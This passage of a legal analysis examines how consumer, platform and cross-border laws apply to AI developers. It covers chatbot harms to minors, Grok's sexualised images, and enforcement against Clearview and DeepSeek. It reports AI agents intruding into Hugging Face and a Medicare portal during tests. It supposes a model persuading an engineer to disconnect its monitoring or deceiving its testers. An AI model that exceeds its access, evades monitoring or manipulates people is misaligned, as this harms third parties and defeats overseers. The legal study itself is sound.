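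In Texas, a private plaintiff must generally show that he relied on the deception, but the provision that lets the attorney general sue contains no such requirement. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) describes a strategy of stretching an already broad statute to increase the pressure on technology companies.

The remedy Texas proposes is more radical than its claims. It wants the court to keep ChatGPT from minors in the state and to forbid OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until an independent, court-approved evaluator has reviewed its safeguards and approved the release. That would give Texas a licensing system for frontier models under a 1973 consumer law. A court is unlikely to order it, because an injunction should correct the violation the state has proved, and false advertising about one chatbot does not justify vetting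 every later model. A settlement could go further than a judge would. In August, Meta agreed to new child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

### Garcia, Raine and the free-speech defence

Families have sued over the most serious harms. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. She claimed product liability, negligence and a breach of Florida's consumer statute, partly because characters had presented themselves as real people and as a therapist.

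In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed, including the consumer claim. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses the case as a model of an agent that drifts away from anything its user asked for, and argues that courts should use the stored conversation to find where it drifted. In a consumer case, the same log would show what the product told the customer.

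Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words, relying on its users' right to receive speech, as a video game company can rely on its players'. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model qualified. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the question.

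There is a good case for giving chatbot answers some First Amendment protection. People use chatbots to read about politics, religion and medicine, and without protection, a government could order every chatbot to praise it. Developers also make choices about a model's values and tone, which somewhat resemble an editor's choices. But nobody at the company chose or read the particular sentences that reached Setzer. Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt about content moderation in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), asking whether a platform still expresses anything of its own when it leaves the decision to an AI model.

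Consumer law can avoid much of this dispute. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so regulators can act against any misleading claims in OpenAI's advertisements and safety promises, whether or not ChatGPT's answers are protected. A plea not to cancel a subscription is arguably commercial speech too. The First Amendment defence is much stronger when a state objects to the substance of an answer. It would be a serious obstacle to the Texas injunction, which would stop a model from producing anything until an official approved it.

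In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died that April, based their case on ChatGPT's design and testing. They alleged that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. They also alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o before a competitor's product. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

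The Raines' consumer claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which does not provide damages. Its value is the injunction, under which they wanted age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. Any compensation would come from the product liability and negligence claims, where they must prove that the design caused the death. Both cases therefore use consumer law in a supporting role. (Whether section 230 protects a chatbot's developer is a separate question about platform law.)

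### False claims about safety

A developer may be liable for falsely telling customers that it has prevented its model from doing harm, even if it could not have prevented that harm. The FTC took this approach in 2024 against Evolv, which sold AI-powered weapon scanners to schools. It alleged that Evolv had overstated what its scanners could detect, and cited a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing.

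American law also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. This matters for frontier models because much of what developers say about them is uncertain. If a company tells customers that its agents cannot act outside their permissions, it needs evidence from tests that would have revealed such behavior. One example of this type of case is the allegation in the October suits, reported by Fortune, that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety testing.

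However, many safety statements, such as a promise to take safety seriously or a mission to benefit humanity, are too vague for a court to find false. The detailed claims are mostly in technical reports that few consumers read, such as the system cards released with new models, and OpenAI could argue that nobody chose ChatGPT because of a paragraph about sandboxing. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, especially those about health or safety, but a company can rebut that presumption. A regulator would have a much stronger case over a claim in an advertisement or on a sign-up page than over one in a system card.

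### Is a hack during an internal test a consumer matter?

On 3 August, 15 states wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face intrusion and raised the possibility that OpenAI had broken privacy and consumer protection laws. The states cited no statute and identified no misled consumer in the letter, which was on the Iowa Attorney General's letterhead. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks, until it could show that it could run those tests safely.

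The Alabama Attorney General then issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) as part of an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Its 16 requests cover the intrusion, the safety measures around the test and any other unauthorised access by an OpenAI model. According to the Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state is investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke Alabama's consumer laws. Arámburo and Khanna's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it was already reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish the findings.

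The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that none of the subpoena's requests mentions Alabama consumers or conduct directed at the state. OpenAI could contest the subpoena on that ground. It could also argue that the model was being tested, nobody had bought it, and the victim was another technology company.

*Neovi* is the best authority that injury to a stranger can count. Fraudsters had used the company's software to draw cheques on other people's accounts, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding of unfairness even though most of those who lost money had never dealt with the company. Hugging Face also had to pay for investigating and rebuilding its systems, and it could hardly have avoided an attack by a model it didn't know existed. OpenAI would argue that such tests benefit everyone by revealing dangerous capabilities, but that justifies only the testing,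 not the weak containment.

The analogy is limited because Neovi's software was on sale and its normal commercial use caused the losses, while OpenAI's test was research. A state could reply that OpenAI was testing a product it meant to sell, but by that argument almost anything a company does in a laboratory would count as trade, including a chemical spill. The unfairness claim is therefore weak. A deception claim would be stronger if Alabama found that OpenAI had told customers its testing was secure when staff had seen evidence that it was not.

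The subpoena may be more useful as a source of evidence than as the start of a consumer case. Request eight is for the names of every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test, and request nine is for the related documents. In the hacking cases, the missing element was a person who knew what the AI agents were doing. A consumer investigator doesn't need to prove that knowledge, but could find evidence of it. However, employees may hesitate to raise concerns if their names would go on a list for the state, despite the whistleblower protection that the 15 states demanded.

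### Persuasion with nothing to sell

In the largest experiment on AI persuasion, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models and measured how far their opinions moved (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a particular method of persuasion increased its effect by up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

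This is a clear demonstration of a dangerous capability, and consumer law hardly touches it. Suppose a campaign group uses such a model to turn voters against a candidate with false claims about her record. The voters are not buying anything, so the falsehood cannot be material to a choice about a product, and a changed vote is not the kind of injury that unfairness covers. The EU directive has the same limit, because it protects transactional decisions. (The EU's AI Act separately bans some harmful manipulation, whether or not anyone is selling something.)

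Consumer law could apply if a developer misdescribed its model's politics, for example by advertising an assistant as neutral while secretly training it to favour one party. Missouri's attorney general took a similar approach in July 2025, when he demanded information from four technology companies because some chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. But such a ranking is an opinion, and the free-speech defence is strongest when a state punishes a company for its chatbot's opinion of a politician.

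These laws also do not cover manipulation of a developer's own staff. If an internal model persuaded an engineer to disconnect its monitoring, the engineer would not be a consumer, and the model might have no customers yet. Employment law and the company's own rules might apply to the engineer, but neither gives a regulator power over the model.

A model's deception of its testers could become a consumer protection matter if the company then advertised the model as safe on the strength of their results. The advertisement would be false even if everyone at the company believed it. A regulator would still have to show that the claim was material and that a reasonable customer would have taken it as more than puffery. The company might also be able to show that its tests were a reasonable basis for the claim, given what it knew at the time. A company that kept the model for internal use and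 advertised nothing would have made no claim for a regulator to challenge.

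## Are AI developers shielded or bound by the laws on online platforms?

Laws on online platforms mostly neither shield nor bind AI developers. A developer probably cannot claim a platform's legal protection for answers its own model generated, and it has a platform's duties only when the model is part of certain public services, such as a search engine or a social network. The European Union has gone furthest, by treating ChatGPT as a search engine.

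A newspaper that prints a libel is liable for it because an editor chose to print it, but a website with millions of users cannot check every post. If it were liable for all of them, it would have to delete anything doubtful. Legislators therefore protected intermediaries from liability for their users' content. In Europe, hosts keep this protection only if they act on illegal material they learn about. American law requires much less. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a site has generally kept its protection even after someone complained to it about a defamatory post.

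All of this assumes that somebody else wrote the material. When a chatbot answers a question, the user has typed only the question.

### Who is the author under section 230?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". According to *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring on a case about Instagram, a defendant claiming this immunity must show that it runs an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that the information comes from someone else.

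The last condition is the hardest for a chatbot's developer to meet. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Several parties can meet that definition at once, so the contribution of a user's prompt does not by itself exclude the developer.

The Norwegian complaint about ChatGPT illustrates the case for treating the developer as a creator. ChatGPT had falsely described a man as the murderer of his children. No website had published that claim, so nobody except the model's developer could have created it. Justice Gorsuch made a similar point at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, saying that AI can produce content that goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" what others wrote, as quoted in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Chris Cox, who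 co-wrote section 230 as a congressman, also regards the chatbot as the speaker, according to Reason.

The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, as a search engine does when it excerpts pages in response to a query. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result had placed a man's name right after a phrase about indecency with a child, which came from a different case on the same page. He sued, and a federal appeals court held that section 230 protected Google even though its software had chosen and trimmed the excerpt. But Google's excerpt reproduced words from the page, while a model composes new sentences.

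The argument is stronger for some uses than for others. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, a developer has a decent defence if a user pastes in a libel and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, or if the chatbot accurately quotes a web page, but a poor one if the model invents the libel.

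Most of the rulings so far come from trial courts, and several concern Meta's advertising tools rather than chatbots. In March 2026 a federal court in California rejected Meta's section 230 defence in *Bouck* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped to write the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, contrasts this with *Suddeth*, decided the same month, in which Meta's defence succeeded because the plaintiffs had focused on how its algorithms spread the material. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost because the court later held that federal securities law barred their claims. Using AI to remove posts is legally safer for a platform than using it to write them. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), described in Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the same California court held that X kept its section 230 protection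 when it moderated content with generative AI.

Developers themselves seem to doubt the section 230 defence. Character Technologies relied on free speech in the Garcia case, and a lawyer quoted in Fortune (2025) observed that it never pleaded section 230. Even a successful defence would cover only part of a typical lawsuit, because plaintiffs can also sue over the product's design. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that courts have sometimes let claims about safety features and system design proceed where a claim about published content would have failed.

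Section 230 also has an exception for federal criminal law. If the Justice Department charged a developer with hacking, or with aiding a user who hacked, the developer could not rely on section 230. The exception does not cover state law, so whether section 230 applies matters a good deal in the suits by Florida, Texas and other states. OpenAI could plead section 230 against claims about ChatGPT's answers, but not against claims about its own advertisements. Section 230 is of little use in a dispute like Hugging Face's, because a company whose servers an agent has entered is not complaining about anything the developer published.

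### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) both shields online platforms from liability and imposes duties on them. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for information stored by a user as long as the host does not know that the information is illegal, or removes it quickly once it does. The exemption may apply to a stolen customer list that a user uploads to a chatbot, because the user supplied it. The chatbot's reply does not come from a user, so the developer would probably be responsible for it under each country's ordinary law.

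The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Outside auditors check their compliance, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

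On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI had reported around 159 million monthly users, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, so nobody has yet tested how the duties work for a chatbot.

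The designation could also help OpenAI a little, because the DSA defines a search engine as a type of intermediary and OpenAI may argue that it deserves an intermediary's protection. It can probably claim that protection for the links ChatGPT finds, but its claim is weaker for the sentences ChatGPT writes around them.

It is unclear how much of the underlying model the Commission can examine. Article 34 covers risks from a service and its "related systems", including algorithms, and it would be odd to leave out the model that writes the answers. Those risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to public security, so the Commission could ask OpenAI how it stops ChatGPT from giving criminals working attack code. Article 34 would then impose one of the few duties in existing law that deal with a hacking capability before anyone uses it, but only as far as users can reach that capability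 through ChatGPT.

### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The DSA, unlike consumer law, applies even when nobody buys anything. Article 34 requires very large services to consider negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. If a chatbot with 159 million European users persuades people partly by making less accurate claims, as models did in the large British experiment, the effect on civic discourse is foreseeable even if no single conversation is illegal.

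Emotional dependence could count as a systemic risk too. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the DSA, partly out of concern that endless new videos could put users into an "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay seems at least as suitable a target as an infinite scroll. But no companion app has been large enough for the Commission to designate, so the rule would apply mainly to general assistants that people also use for company.

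The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, accuses Meta of failing to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements, including AI-generated ones that impersonate public figures. The Commission does not have to trace a particular loss to a particular message. This approach would suit manipulation by a model, which is hard to prove in any single conversation. However, the company writes the first assessment of its own risks and may play them down.

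### Britain's Online Safety Act

Whether the Online Safety Act 2023 covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot is designed. Ofcom (2026) explains that the Act applies to services where users share material with one another, to search services, and to services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, the duties on illegal content generally do not apply to answers written without a web search, unless users can share them on the service.

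So if a chatbot encourages a lonely user to kill himself in a private conversation, whether its provider has broken the Act may depend on whether the software looked something up first. This makes little sense as a way to protect people.

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State fix this by amending the Online Safety Act through regulations, to deal with illegal AI-generated content and with the use of AI services for "priority offences", the crimes the Act treats as most serious. The government has not yet used the power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announces a consultation that opened on 8 December and runs until 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year. The consultation covers chatbots, image generators and tools that act on a user's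 behalf.

The new regulations would probably do more about abusive images than about hacking or manipulation. The list of priority offences includes fraud, child sexual abuse and foreign interference in British politics, but not computer misuse. Ministers would have to add hacking to the list before they could require AI services to prevent it in the same way. The regulations also could not cover manipulation that breaks no criminal law, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) criticises the Act's focus on illegal conduct because it leaves out dangerous but lawful content. A separate statute from April lets ministers restrict children's access to particular online services or features, which could include chatbots.

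### Grok

Regulators have tested these laws hardest on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok is available as a separate app and through an account on the social network X, where users can ask it questions in public. In late 2025 and early 2026, it undressed people in photographs at users' request. The German broadcaster DW reports that it produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks. At least 23,000 showed children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

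Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Grok's images appeared in public threads on X, so X had to assess the risk of illegal content and take it down quickly. Ofcom could not investigate xAI over illegal images from the separate Grok app, although the model was much the same, because users were not sharing the images with each other in that app.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, in certain circumstances, accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could still see age-restricted pornography. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. In October, Ofcom set aside the part of the investigation covering duties that specifically protect children, without making any finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It has not issued even a provisional decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever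 is greater.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, identifies Articles 34 and 35 as the legal basis, so the case is about whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that platforms should not be able to leave out an integrated service when they describe their risks. I find this convincing, because otherwise a company could avoid the duty by putting its riskiest feature in a sister company. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December.

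Other authorities used different laws. Britain's Information Commissioner is investigating both X and xAI under data protection law, which does not depend on whether users can share the images, so this inquiry has a better chance than the other British one of reaching xAI, the developer. California also opened an inquiry, French prosecutors began a criminal investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

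X told Ofcom within weeks that it had taken measures to stop the images, so the pressure had some effect. But nearly a year later, neither of the two main platform regulators has ruled on whether X broke the law. Vergnolle worries that if they cannot act when the illegality is so clear, they will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. The EU has meanwhile banned AI "nudification" tools under its AI Act, and she asks whether enforcing its existing rules would have been better.

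A court in Hamburg dealt with Grok much faster. Grok had claimed on X that Campact, a German campaign group, was funded by taxpayers, when it is funded by donations. Campact sued, and in September 2025 the court issued an interim order forbidding xAI to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 if it did. The court held xAI responsible because the statement had appeared on its own Grok account. The order concerns one false sentence and rests on ordinary German law protecting reputation, not on the DSA. It still supports the view that a model's statements count as the developer's own, at least when the model posts in public under the developer's name.

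### Sites that host downloadable models

A site that lets people upload models for others to download fits the definition of an intermediary much better than a chatbot does. The best known is Hugging Face, which was broken into in July. Someone could upload an open-weight model trained to break into company networks and advertise it for that purpose.

In the EU, the site is a host under the DSA. It has no general duty to check what users upload, but it must give people a way to report illegal material. Once a report makes the illegality clear to a careful host without detailed legal analysis, the host is treated as knowing about it and loses its protection if it does not act. This case is easy because the advertisement shows the criminal purpose that EU law on hacking tools requires. A general-purpose model with its safeguards removed is a much harder case, because it may have been altered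 for research, and a host could reasonably say that it cannot tell whether distributing it is illegal.

American law would usually protect a site that hosts a hacking model against a civil claim by a hacked company, since the model came from someone else. *United States v. EZ Lynk*, one of the cases in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026), shows the limit of that protection. EZ Lynk ran something like an app store for software that customises vehicles, and the government accused it of helping drivers disable their emissions controls. In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the case under section 230, because the company had allegedly worked with the people who made the illegal software. That reasoning would protect a site that only stores model files, but it might not protect one that helped to test and improve a hacking model. No federal statute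 requires a site to remove such a model when someone complains.

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The Act also lets authorised officers order platforms to remove unlawful weapons content. Neither provision covers a hacking model. The Online Safety Act's duties also fit a hacking model poorly because, outside the priority offences, they cover only crimes against individuals.

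A report to a British site could still matter under the belief offence in the Computer Misuse Act, because a detailed warning from a security researcher might convince the site's managers that hackers are likely to use the model. The Crime and Policing Act also made it easier to hold a company liable for this offence. Since 29 June 2026, a company generally commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, unless the whole offence takes place abroad.

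An Australian online safety standard that took effect in December 2024 explicitly covers model-hosting sites, but it mainly concerns child abuse and terrorist material.

### Models with no public

The DSA applies to services that a company offers to users, and the Online Safety Act to services that people can reach over the internet. Britain's new power over AI has the same limit, because it defines an AI service as an internet service. None of these laws covers a model that only its developer's staff can use. They did not require OpenAI to assess the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and designating ChatGPT would not have changed that, since the agents were not part of ChatGPT. If such a model opened accounts on X and tried to influence an election, X would have duties about the posts, but platform law would require nothing of the laboratory that ran the model.

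## Can a country enforce these laws against a foreign laboratory?

A country can usually enforce its laws against a foreign laboratory that has an office, money or paying customers there. If the laboratory has none of these, the country can do very little unless the laboratory's own government helps. The strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, so most countries that want to act against a dangerous model have to enforce their laws against a foreign company.

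A case against a foreign laboratory can fail because the authorities cannot get evidence or serve orders abroad, or because they cannot collect the fine or bring anyone to court. It can also fail because the statute does not cover conduct abroad, but this seldom happens.

### Which statutes cover conduct abroad?

Article 3 of the GDPR covers any company with an establishment in the EU, such as OpenAI's subsidiary in Dublin, wherever the company handles the data. It also covers a company without an EU office that offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A website does not count as an offer just because Europeans can open it. Authorities look for signs that the company wanted European customers, such as prices in euros. Britain applies the same tests to companies that deal with people in the UK.

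Australia's hacking offences have extended geographical jurisdiction under the Criminal Code. They apply if any of the conduct or its result occurs in Australia, or if the accused is an Australian citizen or company. A command sent from California to a server in Canberra therefore falls within the Code, as in the Medicare case. A foreigner who acted entirely abroad has a defence if the country where he acted has no corresponding offence, and the Attorney-General must consent to the prosecution. The defence would seldom help an American laboratory, because the CFAA contains closely matching offences.

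The CFAA does the same through its definition of a "protected computer", which since 2001 has expressly included computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communication. American prosecutors can therefore charge a foreigner who hacks an American company, and often an American who hacks a server abroad.

### Clearview AI in the British courts

Clearview AI, an American company, is the best test case for enforcing these laws against a foreign company. It collects photographs of faces from the web and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces and security agencies. In May 2022, Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal held in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction because the company's clients were foreign law enforcement and security bodies.

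The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. Its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), explains that monitoring behaviour can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that someone can later profile a person, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by its customers. A foreign company that sold an AI tool for unmasking anonymous critics would therefore find it hard to escape the law by arguing that only its customers were monitoring anyone. A foreign laboratory that copies British websites to train a general model, but offers nothing in Britain, has a better argument that the law does not apply, because it does not collect the text to profile particular people.

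The ruling may be overturned on appeal. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment has been reported. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments puts it outside the law's scope. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business.

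Even if the Commissioner wins, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, which must still decide whether Clearview broke the law. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* argued in 2025 that a delay of almost three and a half years since the fine showed how hard it is to regulate global technology companies. The delay is now more than four and a half years.

### Fines that nobody can collect

EU authorities did not face this jurisdiction problem, because Clearview did not challenge their decisions. Most of the dates and amounts below come from PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*.

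| Country | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5 million, under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million more, for ignoring the first order |
| Netherlands | May 2024, announced in September | €30.5 million, and up to about €5 million more for non-compliance |

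Clearview is not known to have paid any of these fines. France gave it two months to prove that it had complied, and it sent nothing, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. A spokesperson for the French regulator confirmed in 2023 that it had received no money (TechCrunch, *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again for failing to comply*). When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it said that it did not expect payment, DutchNews (2024) reported. It also issued four orders that effectively required Clearview to stop operating in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

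Any national authority can fine Clearview, but the company can ignore the fines because it has no European establishment whose assets an authority could seize. American courts will often enforce a foreign judgment in a private dispute, but they traditionally do not collect another government's fines. OpenAI, by contrast, has a Dublin subsidiary and many European subscribers whose payments it would not want to lose. The subsidiary let OpenAI defeat the Italian fine, but it also means that Ireland could collect a fine of its own.

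A country can also put pressure on a foreign company's local customers or pursue its managers personally. The Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect heavy fines. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which punishes some breaches of data protection law with prison. The group hopes to put Clearview's executives at risk of arrest if they travel to Europe.

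### Blocking DeepSeek

An authority that cannot collect a fine may still be able to keep the service out of the country. Italy tried this with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. In January 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two companies behind the chatbot how they used personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante called the reply completely insufficient in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

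South Korea got further by negotiating. In February 2025 its privacy commission announced that DeepSeek had agreed to suspend new downloads after accepting that it had not fully considered Korean privacy law (The Korea Times, 2025). People could still use the website (Nover, *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*). In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025).

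The data included the full text of what people had typed, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped those transfers on 10 April, after the commission intervened, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Later that month it published a privacy policy in Korean, and downloads resumed. DeepSeek had accepted only part of what the commission recommended, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Still, it complied considerably more than Clearview has in Europe, probably because it wanted Korean users.

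In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner instead reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA. Both companies have offices and a great deal of money in Europe, so they have much more reason than DeepSeek to take a European regulator seriously.

### What a block achieves when anyone can download the model

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes that anyone may use and modify the model. An Italian can download a copy and run it at home, and several American cloud companies offer DeepSeek's models on their own servers.

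A copy of DeepSeek's model running on an Italian laptop hardly matters for the Garante's purposes, because the Garante objected to what happened to users' data and a local copy sends nothing to Beijing. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the text of the order, covers only data that the companies process within the DeepSeek service. It does not cover an Italian firm that builds its own chatbot on the downloaded model, but that firm is then a data controller with an Italian address, so the Garante can easily fine it.

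If the danger were the model's ability to write attack code, the block would achieve almost nothing. It would stop casual users of the app, but a hacker would download the weights, remove the safeguards and keep working. Even if an authority got a hosting site to remove the weights, other copies would remain. Blocks therefore work best against companion apps and other hosted services, because their harm depends on a continuing relationship between the user and the company.

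### Extradition

A criminal case usually requires the defendant to be in court. Extradition is the formal process by which one country hands a person over to another for trial. It applies only to people, so a country could seek to extradite an OpenAI engineer but not OpenAI itself.

The main condition for extradition is dual criminality, meaning the act must be a crime in both countries. Courts compare the conduct, not the names of the offences. Treaties also set a minimum seriousness, and American ones usually require that the offence be punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries. The basic CFAA offence carries a year at most, so a simple intrusion may not qualify even though both countries forbid it.

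Dual criminality matters a great deal for AI because countries differ most over whether carelessness is a crime. Suppose an American laboratory's agent wipes a Dutch ministry's database, and a Dutch prosecutor charges an engineer with negligently damaging data. An American court would ask whether the same conduct is a crime in the United States. Carelessness is not enough under the CFAA, so the engineer would probably not be extradited. A country that makes its own hacking laws stricter therefore gains little against laboratories in countries that have not done the same.

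Noyb's complaint has the same weakness. The Austrian offence carries at most a year in prison, and collecting public photographs is not in itself a federal crime in the United States, so Clearview's executives are at risk only if they travel.

Many countries, including China and Russia, also refuse to extradite their own citizens. In 2000 the FBI used a fake job interview in Seattle to lure and arrest Alexey Ivanov, a Russian who had broken into American companies' computers. Agents then used passwords they had recorded during the visit to copy evidence from servers in Russia, and Russia's security service opened a hacking case against an FBI agent.

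Friendly governments sometimes refuse extradition too. Britain declined to send the hackers Gary McKinnon (in 2012) and Lauri Love (in 2018) to the United States, mainly because of their health.

### Getting the evidence

The key evidence in a case against a laboratory is the agent's logs and the staff's messages, which are on the company's own systems. A foreign regulator can ask for them, but often depends on the company's goodwill to get them. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to an Australian Senate hearing on 1 October 2026, citing short notice, though both appeared before another parliamentary committee five days later.

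Police can use treaties such as the Budapest Convention, which had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Each party keeps a contact point open day and night and can ask another party to have a company quickly preserve data, such as AI logs that the company might otherwise delete long before a formal request for them arrives. The formal request goes through the other government, which can take many months, and that government may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. The convention can also be the legal basis for extradition between parties that have no separate extradition treaty.

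Britain and Australia each have a faster arrangement with the United States, under which their police can send orders directly to American companies in serious cases. Australian police could use it to get the chat logs of an Australian user who had asked a model to attack a hospital. But the orders cannot target Americans or people in the United States, so police cannot use them to investigate an American laboratory's own staff.

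These treaties serve criminal investigations. They do not help a data protection authority collect a fine.

### The UN cybercrime convention

China and Russia have not joined the Budapest Convention, but both have signed the newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia first proposed. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* describes it as the first global framework for sharing electronic evidence of all serious offences. The Budapest Convention already lets its parties request electronic evidence of any crime, so the main gain is that countries such as China and Russia have signed the new treaty. British police investigating a Chinese laboratory could make a request under a treaty that both countries had signed, though China could still refuse.

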